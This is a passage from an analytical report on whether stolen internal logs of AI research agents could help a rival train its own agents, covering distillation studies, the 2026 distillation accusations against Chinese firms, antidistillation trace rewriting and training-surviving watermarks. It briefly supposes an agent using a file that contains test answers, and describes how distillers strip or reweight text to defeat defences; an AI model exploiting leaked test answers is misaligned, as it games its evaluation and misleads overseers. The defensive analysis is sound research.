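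The studies of trained research agents provide little evidence about this kind of judgment. Cai, Du, Liu and their colleagues all gave the agent a task and a way to score it, so their results can show that a student chooses better experiments within a task, but not that it chooses better tasks. Even within a task, good choices are hard to characterise. Zou and colleagues found that successful agents tended to improve the score early, move further from the original code and concentrate on fewer directions, but the last two correlations were very weak (0.12 and −0.14, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect relationship).

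Novel ideas are also hard to identify in a log. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on seven machine learning competitions that called for new methods, and the agents struggled. Ideas that a language model rated as innovative did not reliably perform well. Those agents are now old, but the warning about ratings is still useful. A thief who asked a model to pick the most original runs might train the rival model on ideas that sounded clever but did not work.

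A student can find results that its teacher never found, even though imitation does not reward experiments that the teacher would never have tried. A system can propose many variations, test them and build on the best, so ordinary proposals can lead to an unusually good solution. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent beat the best published human result on six of 20 research tasks, and its advantage over other agents came from search and evaluation rather than from training on research logs. But this kind of search needs a score, as reinforcement learning does, and there is no obvious way to score whether a question was worth asking.

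The rival probably doesn't need its model to choose research questions, because it employs researchers who can do that, just as people still set the priorities at OpenAI. A student model that carried out their ideas quickly and reliably would be very useful even if it had no judgment about what to study. That limit would matter more if companies began to let their agents choose the questions, but then the victim's logs would also start to include those choices.

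### How quickly the skill goes out of date

By the time a rival has stolen, cleaned and trained on a set of logs, newer models may already have the same skill. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same harness, the average percentile after 24 hours rose from 71.8 to 81.5. The newer model reached 71.7 in three hours. Its medal rate after 24 hours was 72.2%, up from 57.8%. This 14-point gain is about as large as the 15 points that Du and colleagues' student gained from its research runs, although the competitions and starting models were different.

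A newer model doesn't always help this much. In *MARS* (2026), another study of research agents, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro raised AIDE's medal rate only from 15.6% to 17.8%, which is within the margin of error. The share of runs that produced a valid submission fell from 68.9% to 55.6%. An old harness can prevent a new model from using much of its ability, so a student trained for a particular harness may stay competitive longer than its general ability suggests.

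In the command-line experiment by Li, Shi and colleagues, training on the teacher's runs raised an older Qwen model only to about the level a newer one reached without that training, so switching to the newer model would have worked about as well. But the newer model also gained more than five points from the same runs, so the logs were still useful after the first student had become outdated.

A rival can therefore keep the logs and train each new base model on them. It will gain less each time if the new models already have more of the skills recorded in the logs. How soon the gain disappears probably depends on the skill. Most new coding models will be able to fix common errors, but experience of running very large training jobs may be rarer in public data and stay useful for longer. No study covered here tracks the value of one set of research logs over several generations of models,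 so any estimate in months would be a guess.

### Which limits money can remove

The table ranks the limits from those with strong evidence and an easy remedy to those with weak evidence and no obvious remedy. It lists computing power separately from the rest of the missing context because money helps much more with computing power.

| Limit | Strength of the evidence | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
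| Harness and search strategy | Strong, from comparisons that used the same model | Public software and engineering work |
| Computing power | Strong for machine learning competitions | Money |
| Weak student model | Strong for small students, thin for large ones | A better base model |
| Errors that build up | Strong in theory, a few points in coding tests | Reinforcement learning, or corrections from another strong model |
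| Ageing | Indirect | Training newer models on the same logs, or obtaining newer logs |
| Private code and data | Mostly argument | Whatever the logs contain, and rebuilding the rest |
| Choice of questions | Mostly argument | The rival's own researchers |

Different rivals would meet these limits in a different order. A small company would first run short of computing power and model strength, and might never get far enough for the choice of questions to matter. A large AI company already has a good harness, many processors and a strong base model. Its most serious limit is probably the ageing of the logs, because its own next model may soon be able to do most of what they could teach.

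Even a well-funded rival needs time to build environments, run reinforcement learning and adapt its harness, and the victim's agents continue to improve in the meantime. If this work takes six months, the logs have to be worth more than six months of the rival's own progress, or at least speed up that progress by more than the work slows it down.

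## How stolen internal logs differ from outputs collected through a public service

A rival can collect examples of another company's agents at work without stealing logs, by giving tasks to the company's public model and saving what it writes. In 2026, American AI companies and the US government accused Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale, against the providers' rules. The benefit of stealing logs is therefore limited to what a rival can't get more easily by querying the model.

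### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). An exchange is a message to the model together with its reply. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three companies violated both this restriction and its terms of service.

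| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, using and coordinating tools |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the total, and all of its share targeted skills that research agents use constantly. Anthropic does not list machine learning research among the targets, so the campaigns are evidence that rivals want agent skills in general rather than research skill in particular.

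Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), MiniMax also ran a service that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The service offered no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax ran it to collect customers' exchanges for training. If so, MiniMax obtained records of customers' real work, which resemble internal logs more than answers to invented prompts do.

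On September 30, OpenAI described a campaign that began in the first week of July and targeted its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The campaign had grown to 15,000 users by July 28, when OpenAI shut it down. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected.

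Sixteen thousand prompts is far fewer than 16 million exchanges, but a model can learn much more from each example if it includes the full reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's student model improved by 15 points on hard science problems after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces for only 10,000 problems. Johnson doesn't say how many of the suspicious prompts succeeded.

The US government made the broadest accusation. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. It says that they extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The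 targets it lists include software engineering, agent skills and reinforcement learning.

The three agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring this data. That figure had convinced investors that a company could build a frontier model very cheaply (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

These accusations concern replies that public models gave to queries, not research logs taken from a company's own systems. OpenAI says the operators in its case did not compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. So even if every accusation is true, the campaigns are not evidence of how well training on stolen logs works. A log theft could also stay secret, since the victim might not notice it and the rival would have no reason to say what it had trained on.

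### The evidence behind the accusations

Anthropic and the three agencies call distillation itself legitimate but object to covert access and to copying without permission. Johnson asked Moonshot to comment on OpenAI's accusation, but the article contains no reply.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over training data. These lawsuits make the companies' complaint look less principled, but they are not evidence about whether the campaigns took place.

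The public has to take much of the evidence on trust. Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from network addresses, account records and, in some cases, reports from other companies, but it doesn't publish the underlying data. OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot and told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons. Outsiders can't easily check such claims because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, every common method of adversarial distillation also has innocent uses.

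Large-scale collection probably happened, since two companies and three government agencies have described similar activity. But their accounts may not be independent, because the agencies could have relied partly on information from the companies.

The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek used several American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those models include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek could not have used either to train the original R1, which came out in January 2025. It could have used them for the updated versions of V3 it released later that year, but not by mid-2025. The error may be only in how the agencies summarised their information, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for fine detail.

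### How much the copied outputs helped

The advisory's most important claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. The agencies infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, but scale shows how much effort a company put into collecting data, not how much its models improved.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, responded to Anthropic's February accusation in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set had 20 billion, so Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made a negligible difference.

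Lambert still doubts that distillation was crucial. Researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher model's outputs, so using the data well is a research problem. The best models also depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, which another model's outputs can't replace. Lambert sees queries to American models partly as a substitute for computing power, which Chinese companies find hard to buy.

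In a later article, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning contributes more of a model's final performance. Distillation is probably most useful when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics. Examples from a leading model can then give the student model a start before a long process of further training. Automated AI research could be another such field for many companies, so this exception may be the part of Lambert's argument most relevant to stolen logs.

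Lambert also disagrees with the US agencies' claim that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Kimi K3. Moonshot's training records would settle the question, but they are private.

Other sceptics reach similar conclusions. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says that outputs from frontier models are an efficient way to start training a student to reason, but are far from the main driver of Chinese companies' progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would temporarily set back some companies, and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies.

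Wildeford and Bearman call for sanctions in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* and worry that copying coding agents could speed up a rival's own AI research, but they say the amount of capability transferred is "unclear and disputed". Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, made a stronger claim in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports him saying that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. However, a model that appears to match another on popular tests may not match it at long research tasks.

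The sceptics have the better argument about the word "core". Nobody has publicly compared a Kimi or MiniMax model with a version trained without the disputed data, and the gains from imitation in the experiments described earlier were largest for small student models that started far behind. Those gains were large enough that the copied outputs may well have helped a good deal with particular skills.

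### What only the logs could provide

The table compares the two sources for a rival that wants to train a research agent.

| | Public service | Stolen internal logs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Released models | Possibly unreleased models |
| Tasks | Chosen by the rival | Chosen by the victim's researchers |
| Reasoning | Usually a summary | Possibly the full trace |
| Experiment results | The rival has to run the experiments | Already in the log |
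| Amount | Limited by price, usage caps and bans | Limited to what the thief copied |
| New questions | Possible while access lasts | Impossible |
| Tools | The rival's own | The victim's |

Stolen logs might come from a model that no customer can query. Interconnects notes that leading companies keep some models for internal use and have them generate training data. Having such a model's outputs may not be an advantage for long, since a model of similar strength could soon go on sale. A stronger model also isn't always a better teacher. Lambert says that developers of open models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers and have often done better with a smaller one, though the agent experiments described earlier gave mixed results on this point.

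The logs would also supply realistic tasks. Lambert says that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set. Cai and colleagues had to invent their research tasks, but a company's internal logs contain problems that its researchers actually wanted to solve, with the code and earlier results that led to them. A rival can ask a public model to invent tasks, as Anthropic says some distillers do, but it can't find out that way what another company's researchers are working on.

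Internal logs may also contain the agent's full reasoning, if the company saves it. That could be an advantage, especially on tasks where the agent thinks for a long time between actions. Providers have been making full reasoning harder to get from public models. Anthropic says that Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before responding, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training.

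The recorded results may be the most valuable part of a stolen log, because they are the most expensive to reproduce. If each of 1,000 logged experiments used eight graphics processors for a day, the log contains the results of 8,000 processor-days. A public model could propose 1,000 similar experiments and write the code for them, but the rival would have to pay to run them. A thief can use the results to choose which runs to imitate, or to train a model like Seer's to judge which experiments are promising. However, much internal work doesn't end in a single score, and a score is of little use to anyone who doesn't know exactly what it measures.

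The provider of a public service can monitor customer accounts and cut them off. OpenAI stopped the July campaign within about four weeks. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise providers to subtly change their replies to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Neither measure affects logs that a rival has already copied, though the victim may still notice the theft by monitoring access to its own storage.

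The law may also treat log theft more severely. Wildeford and Bearman say that counting capabilities copied through distillation as trade secrets would be a novel interpretation of one American sanctions law. Confidential records of a company's unpublished research are a much more familiar kind of trade secret.

### What only a live model could provide

A thief can't use stolen logs to see how the victim's agents would handle a new task. Suppose the student model trained on the logs runs most training jobs well but can't diagnose one that has slowed down because of a faulty machine. A rival with access to a strong public model can create 1,000 tasks of this kind and record how that model handles them. The thief has only the examples that the victim's agents happened to encounter, which might be five or none.

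A rival can also have a live model repeat a task, as Cai and colleagues did with GPT-5, and then select the better runs. An internal log may contain only one attempt at a problem, and if that attempt failed, the rival can't get another. Even when the logs contain many attempts at a problem, someone at the victim company chose which problems to attempt repeatedly.

Most importantly, a live model can respond to the student and correct it, as the teachers did in the coding experiments by Lauffer and colleagues and by Li, Qiang and colleagues. It can also grade the student's work, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for this, among other things. Stolen logs provide neither correction nor grading, although a thief could use a different model for both.

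Outputs from a public service are also easier to train on. When a rival uses the model as an agent through the service, its own software normally carries out the actions and returns the results. The recorded runs therefore already fit the rival's tools, and the rival can reuse the environments for reinforcement learning. Stolen logs refer to the victim's tools and files, and they mix valuable experiments with abandoned runs, near-duplicates and long stretches of routine monitoring.

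Stolen logs contain nothing from after the theft, whereas a rival collecting outputs through a public service can switch to new models as they are released, as MiniMax did with Anthropic's new model.

For ordinary coding and tool use, a public service is probably the better source, because the rival can choose the tasks and get corrections. Stolen logs are better for work that customers rarely do or can't afford, such as running very large training jobs, and for anything only an unreleased model can do. A rival that already queries public models would gain only this advantage from stealing logs. None of the experiments described so far measured that advantage, since they all used teachers that the researchers could run themselves or query.

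### How large the logs would be

Cai and colleagues' training data gives a rough idea of size. They kept about 17,000 runs of at most 32,768 tokens each, so

17,000 × 32,768 ≈ 557 million tokens

A token of English text averages about four characters, which take about four bytes to store. At that rate, the whole set takes up at most 2.2 gigabytes, about as much as a standard-definition film. The actual size is smaller because many of the runs were shorter than the limit.

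DeepSeek-R1, a large open model, has 671 billion parameters. Its weights, the stored values of those parameters, take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which is about 300 times the size of the training set. A company that protects its weights partly by limiting how much data can leave its systems would therefore need other protection for its logs.

A real collection of internal logs could be far larger than 2.2 gigabytes. If 17,000 runs averaged a million tokens each, they would take up 68 gigabytes, still only a tenth of the size of R1's weights. Some logging software may also save everything the model reads at each step, including the whole history of the run so far. For a run of 50 equally long steps, the log would then hold about 25 times as much text as the run itself, though the repeated text would compress well. Logs can also include charts, data files and copies of the models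 that the agents trained, and a single saved model could be larger than all the text.

A collection of 557 million tokens is small for fine-tuning. It is less than 3% of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set and less than 0.4% of the lower estimate of what Moonshot and MiniMax collected from Claude. A small collection can still be useful, as Du and colleagues' 636 runs were, if the runs are good and the student model has much room to improve.

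The comparison with weights is only about storage size, not value. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the model itself and need only the hardware and software to run it, while someone who stole 2.2 gigabytes of logs would still have to train a model on them.

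## Altering or marking logs to hinder training on them

An AI company could try to protect its logs by changing them so that its staff can still read them but a model trained on them learns little. Researchers have tested two ways of altering written reasoning, and models trained on the altered text did worse. But neither method changes the commands and results in a log, which are useful training data on their own. A company could also hide a mark in its logs that would show up in a model trained on them. This could expose a theft but would not stop the rival from using the stolen logs.

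### Removing self-talk and reordering conclusions

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, looked for changes to reasoning traces that would affect a student model but not a human reader. Their method, PART, removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that led to it.

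In the invented learning-rate example, the agent noted that its run was ahead for three minutes and then fell behind, and concluded that the higher rate helps early and hurts late. PART would put that conclusion first and the evidence after it. A researcher reading the rewritten log loses almost nothing, but a student model that imitates it has to state the conclusion before working it out.

Self-talk matters because of how training works. The less likely the student thought a token was, the more that token changes the student. Ding and colleagues measure the effect as

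‖g‖² = Σᵢ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p_y

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's raw scores for the possible tokens, pᵢ is the probability it gave to token i, and p_y is the probability it gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. If there are only two possible tokens and the student gave the right one a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.02. If it gave the right one 0.1, the result is 1.62, or 81 times as much. Students kept giving words like "Hmm" low probabilities, so these words had an outsized influence on training. Ding and colleagues consider them nearly empty of reasoning. However, "Wait" often marks the point where a model goes back to check its work, so removing it may also make the checking harder to learn.

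The table shows average scores on four tests of mathematics, programming and science, after training on about 17,000 traces.

| Student | Original traces | PART traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 32.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7 billion | 46.0% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 60.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 69.8% | 63.7% |

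Every student lost six to eleven points. On the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, the largest student fell from 54.2% to 46.9%, or about two of the 30. The comparison has no scores for untrained students, so it doesn't show what share of the benefit of training PART removed. The largest student did better with altered traces than the next largest did with the originals, so a rival could make up the loss by starting from a bigger model.

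Most of the 31 participants in a survey judged PART's version about as informative as the original, but the survey did not ask whether they could find a mistake in it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can make the alterations, adding about 4% to the computation a large reasoning model needs.

### Rewriting the whole trace

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite each trace while keeping the correct answer. They searched automatically for the rewriting instruction that did the most damage to small student models used for testing. The most damaging instruction was to use dense technical language that would be unclear to non-specialists.

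The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the rewriter was OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the students' accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school math word problems.

| Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
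| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

The teacher's own accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6%, because the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. When the rewriter was no larger than the teacher, the accuracy of the Llama student with 3 billion parameters still fell to 30.2%.

These losses are far larger than PART's, but much of the damage probably came from the removal of most of the reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that in the rewritten GSM8K traces published by Ma and colleagues, the median length had fallen from 240 words to two, and 71.7% of the traces had five words or fewer. This would explain why students trained on the rewritten traces did little better than those trained on answers alone.

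In another experiment, Ma and colleagues told the teacher to write in dense technical language from the start, and its students scored within 3% of those trained on ordinary traces. This is further evidence that the language itself probably does little harm.

Ma and colleagues also had a language model rate 150 traces from a harder set of mathematics problems, and the average rating fell only from 4.01 to 3.83 out of 5. Because the traces came from this harder set, we can infer little from the ratings about the two-word traces. The Qwen student's score on the harder problems still fell from 44.2% to 13.7%.

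### What alteration would cost a research company

PART and trace rewriting were designed for text that a company sends to customers. In a research log, they would alter the reasoning but leave the actions and results unchanged. Kopiczko and colleagues' student models learned a lot from actions alone. Even if alteration made the reasoning worthless for training, a thief would therefore still have much of what it wanted.

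The company can't disguise the actions in the same way. If it changes a command, the log no longer shows what the agent ran, and if it changes a score, the log contains a false result.

Altered reasoning is also a worse record of how an agent made its decisions. Suppose an agent uses a file that turns out to contain the test answers. An investigator would want to know whether the agent noticed this before it decided to use the file. PART moves conclusions ahead of the reasoning behind them, so its version may not make this clear. A two-word trace would be no help. Safety monitoring would suffer less, because software could check the original reasoning while the agent is working, before anything is rewritten. But nobody could later search the originals for problems the software missed.

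A company could avoid this by restricting access to the original logs and giving most of its staff an altered copy. The alteration would then protect only against theft of that copy. The company would also need the originals to train its own next model on the logs, because altered reasoning would hinder that training as much as a rival's.

### Judging a defence by the attacker it can withstand

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a defence can be called effective only against a specified attacker. The paper describes an attacker by how many queries it can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the service lets it send and see. It warns that without such a description, a company may wrongly believe it is protected.

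Their example is antidistillation sampling, the defence that largely lost its effect after reinforcement learning in some of Javaheri and colleagues' tests. Deleting repeated passages from the collected text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. With twice as many queries, the student recovered almost all of it at the three weakest settings.

Unlike this attacker, a thief with stolen logs can't ask the victim's model to try again. But the thief can take as long as they want to clean, select and rewrite the logs. Libon and colleagues don't count the effort this takes, since the defender can't control it.

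Allouah and colleagues tested a student that makes better use of the same text. It gives each training example a weight proportional to

exp(ηv)

where v estimates how much one training step on that example would reduce the student's loss on the target task, and η sets how selective the student is. With η = 0.5, an example with v = 2 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with v = 0. Useful traces therefore count for more than garbled ones.

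On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered an ordinary student's accuracy from about 57% to 34%, but the selective student reached 52%. Allouah and colleagues call this result a lower bound on what an attacker could recover, because their student only reweights the text. They recommend judging a defence by how much such a student learns, how much the defence costs to run, and how well people can still check the reasoning.

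PART does well on cost and fairly well on readability, but its resistance to a determined attacker is unknown. It keeps nearly all the information, so a capable model could probably put the reasoning back in its usual order. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's helper model rebuilt useful traces from summaries, which contain much less information. Trace rewriting has had somewhat tougher tests. Ma and colleagues tried student models that paraphrased the rewritten traces or gave more weight to informative steps, and both did even worse than ordinary students. This would be expected if the reasoning is missing rather than disguised. The tests of both methods used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning would make up the loss.

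### Marks that survive training

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in text. Some watermarks carry over into a model trained on the text, where the owner can later test for them.

Ma and colleagues' watermark is a made-up fact. The rewriter inserts a statement such as "x137 = 666" into a tenth of the traces. The owner then prompts a suspect model with "x137 =" and checks whether it answers 666, which an unrelated model would be unlikely to do.

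Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a statistical pattern instead. At each point in the text, a secret key divides all possible tokens into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the teacher slightly favours green ones. The method pushes hardest on tokens that a stand-in student already finds likely, because a real student will learn those most easily. A model that never saw the marked text should choose green tokens half the time. If a suspect chooses them a fraction g of the time over n test passages, the probability of a result at least that high by chance is at most

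p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

A faint mark takes a lot of text to confirm. With g = 0.51, 1,000 passages give p = 0.82, which is no evidence of a mark, while 50,000 give p = 0.00005.

| | Hidden fact (Ma and colleagues) | Green tokens (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the suspect model | Ordinary questions | Its next token after chosen text, or its token probabilities |
| Marked students detected | 55% to 100% with 5 questions, 99% to 100% with 20 | 55% |
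| False alarms | None with 5 questions, up to 2% with 20 | None in 100 unmarked students |
| Teacher's accuracy on GSM8K with the mark | 91.0% | 67% |

The 55% detection rate for green tokens comes from the hardest case, in which the tester sees only the suspect's chosen tokens, doesn't know the suspect's training data and uses a different model as the stand-in. An older version of the green-token method detected 24% under the same conditions. Zero false alarms in 100 students is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which matters if the result is used to accuse someone of theft.

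The hidden fact does at least as well as green tokens on every line of the table, apart from a few false alarms with 20 questions. It also remained detectable after three attempts to remove it, each of which made the student worse. But those tests assumed that the distiller did not know the phrase.

A hidden fact can go into the stored copy after the agent has finished, so it doesn't affect the agent's work. Green tokens change what the agent writes as it works, so they could make its research worse. The marked teacher's accuracy was 67%, while Ma and colleagues measured 88.8% for the same teacher without a mark, under slightly different settings. This suggests that the mark lowered accuracy a great deal. A weaker mark would lower it less but be harder to detect.

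### When a mark would expose a theft

Training on stolen logs can be easier to detect than training on text collected from a public service, because a company that knows which logs were taken can test the suspect model on exactly those logs. Xu and colleagues say that detection is much harder when the tester doesn't know what the student model trained on. If the company also used a separate mark for internal logs, a positive result would point to a leak from its own systems rather than to copied customer replies.

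The green-token signal weakens when marked text is only part of the training data, and a rival would probably mix stolen logs with a lot of other data. The tester also needs access to the rival's model, ideally through a service that lets users write the start of a reply, so that the tester can measure the next token after chosen text. Libon and colleagues note that DeepSeek offers this, while Anthropic has removed it from recent Claude models.

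Some newer marks are made for agents. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) adds extra "hook actions" to logged runs, because collections of runs are often too small for a student model to learn ordinary text watermarks. If the original agent never carried out these actions, the log is no longer an accurate record of its run. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test for such marks that compares how the suspect agent behaves after the real trigger and after a sham one.

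*Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to mark an agent's choice of actions so that the owner can recognise a copied log, even an altered one, using only the log and a secret key. The mark could identify stolen files if they turned up, but it could not show that anyone had trained a model on them.

A rival might use its research agent only for its own research and sell other products that the agent had helped to improve. The victim could then test the agent only if a court or an insider provided access. Even a successful test would come after the rival had trained the agent and perhaps used it for months.
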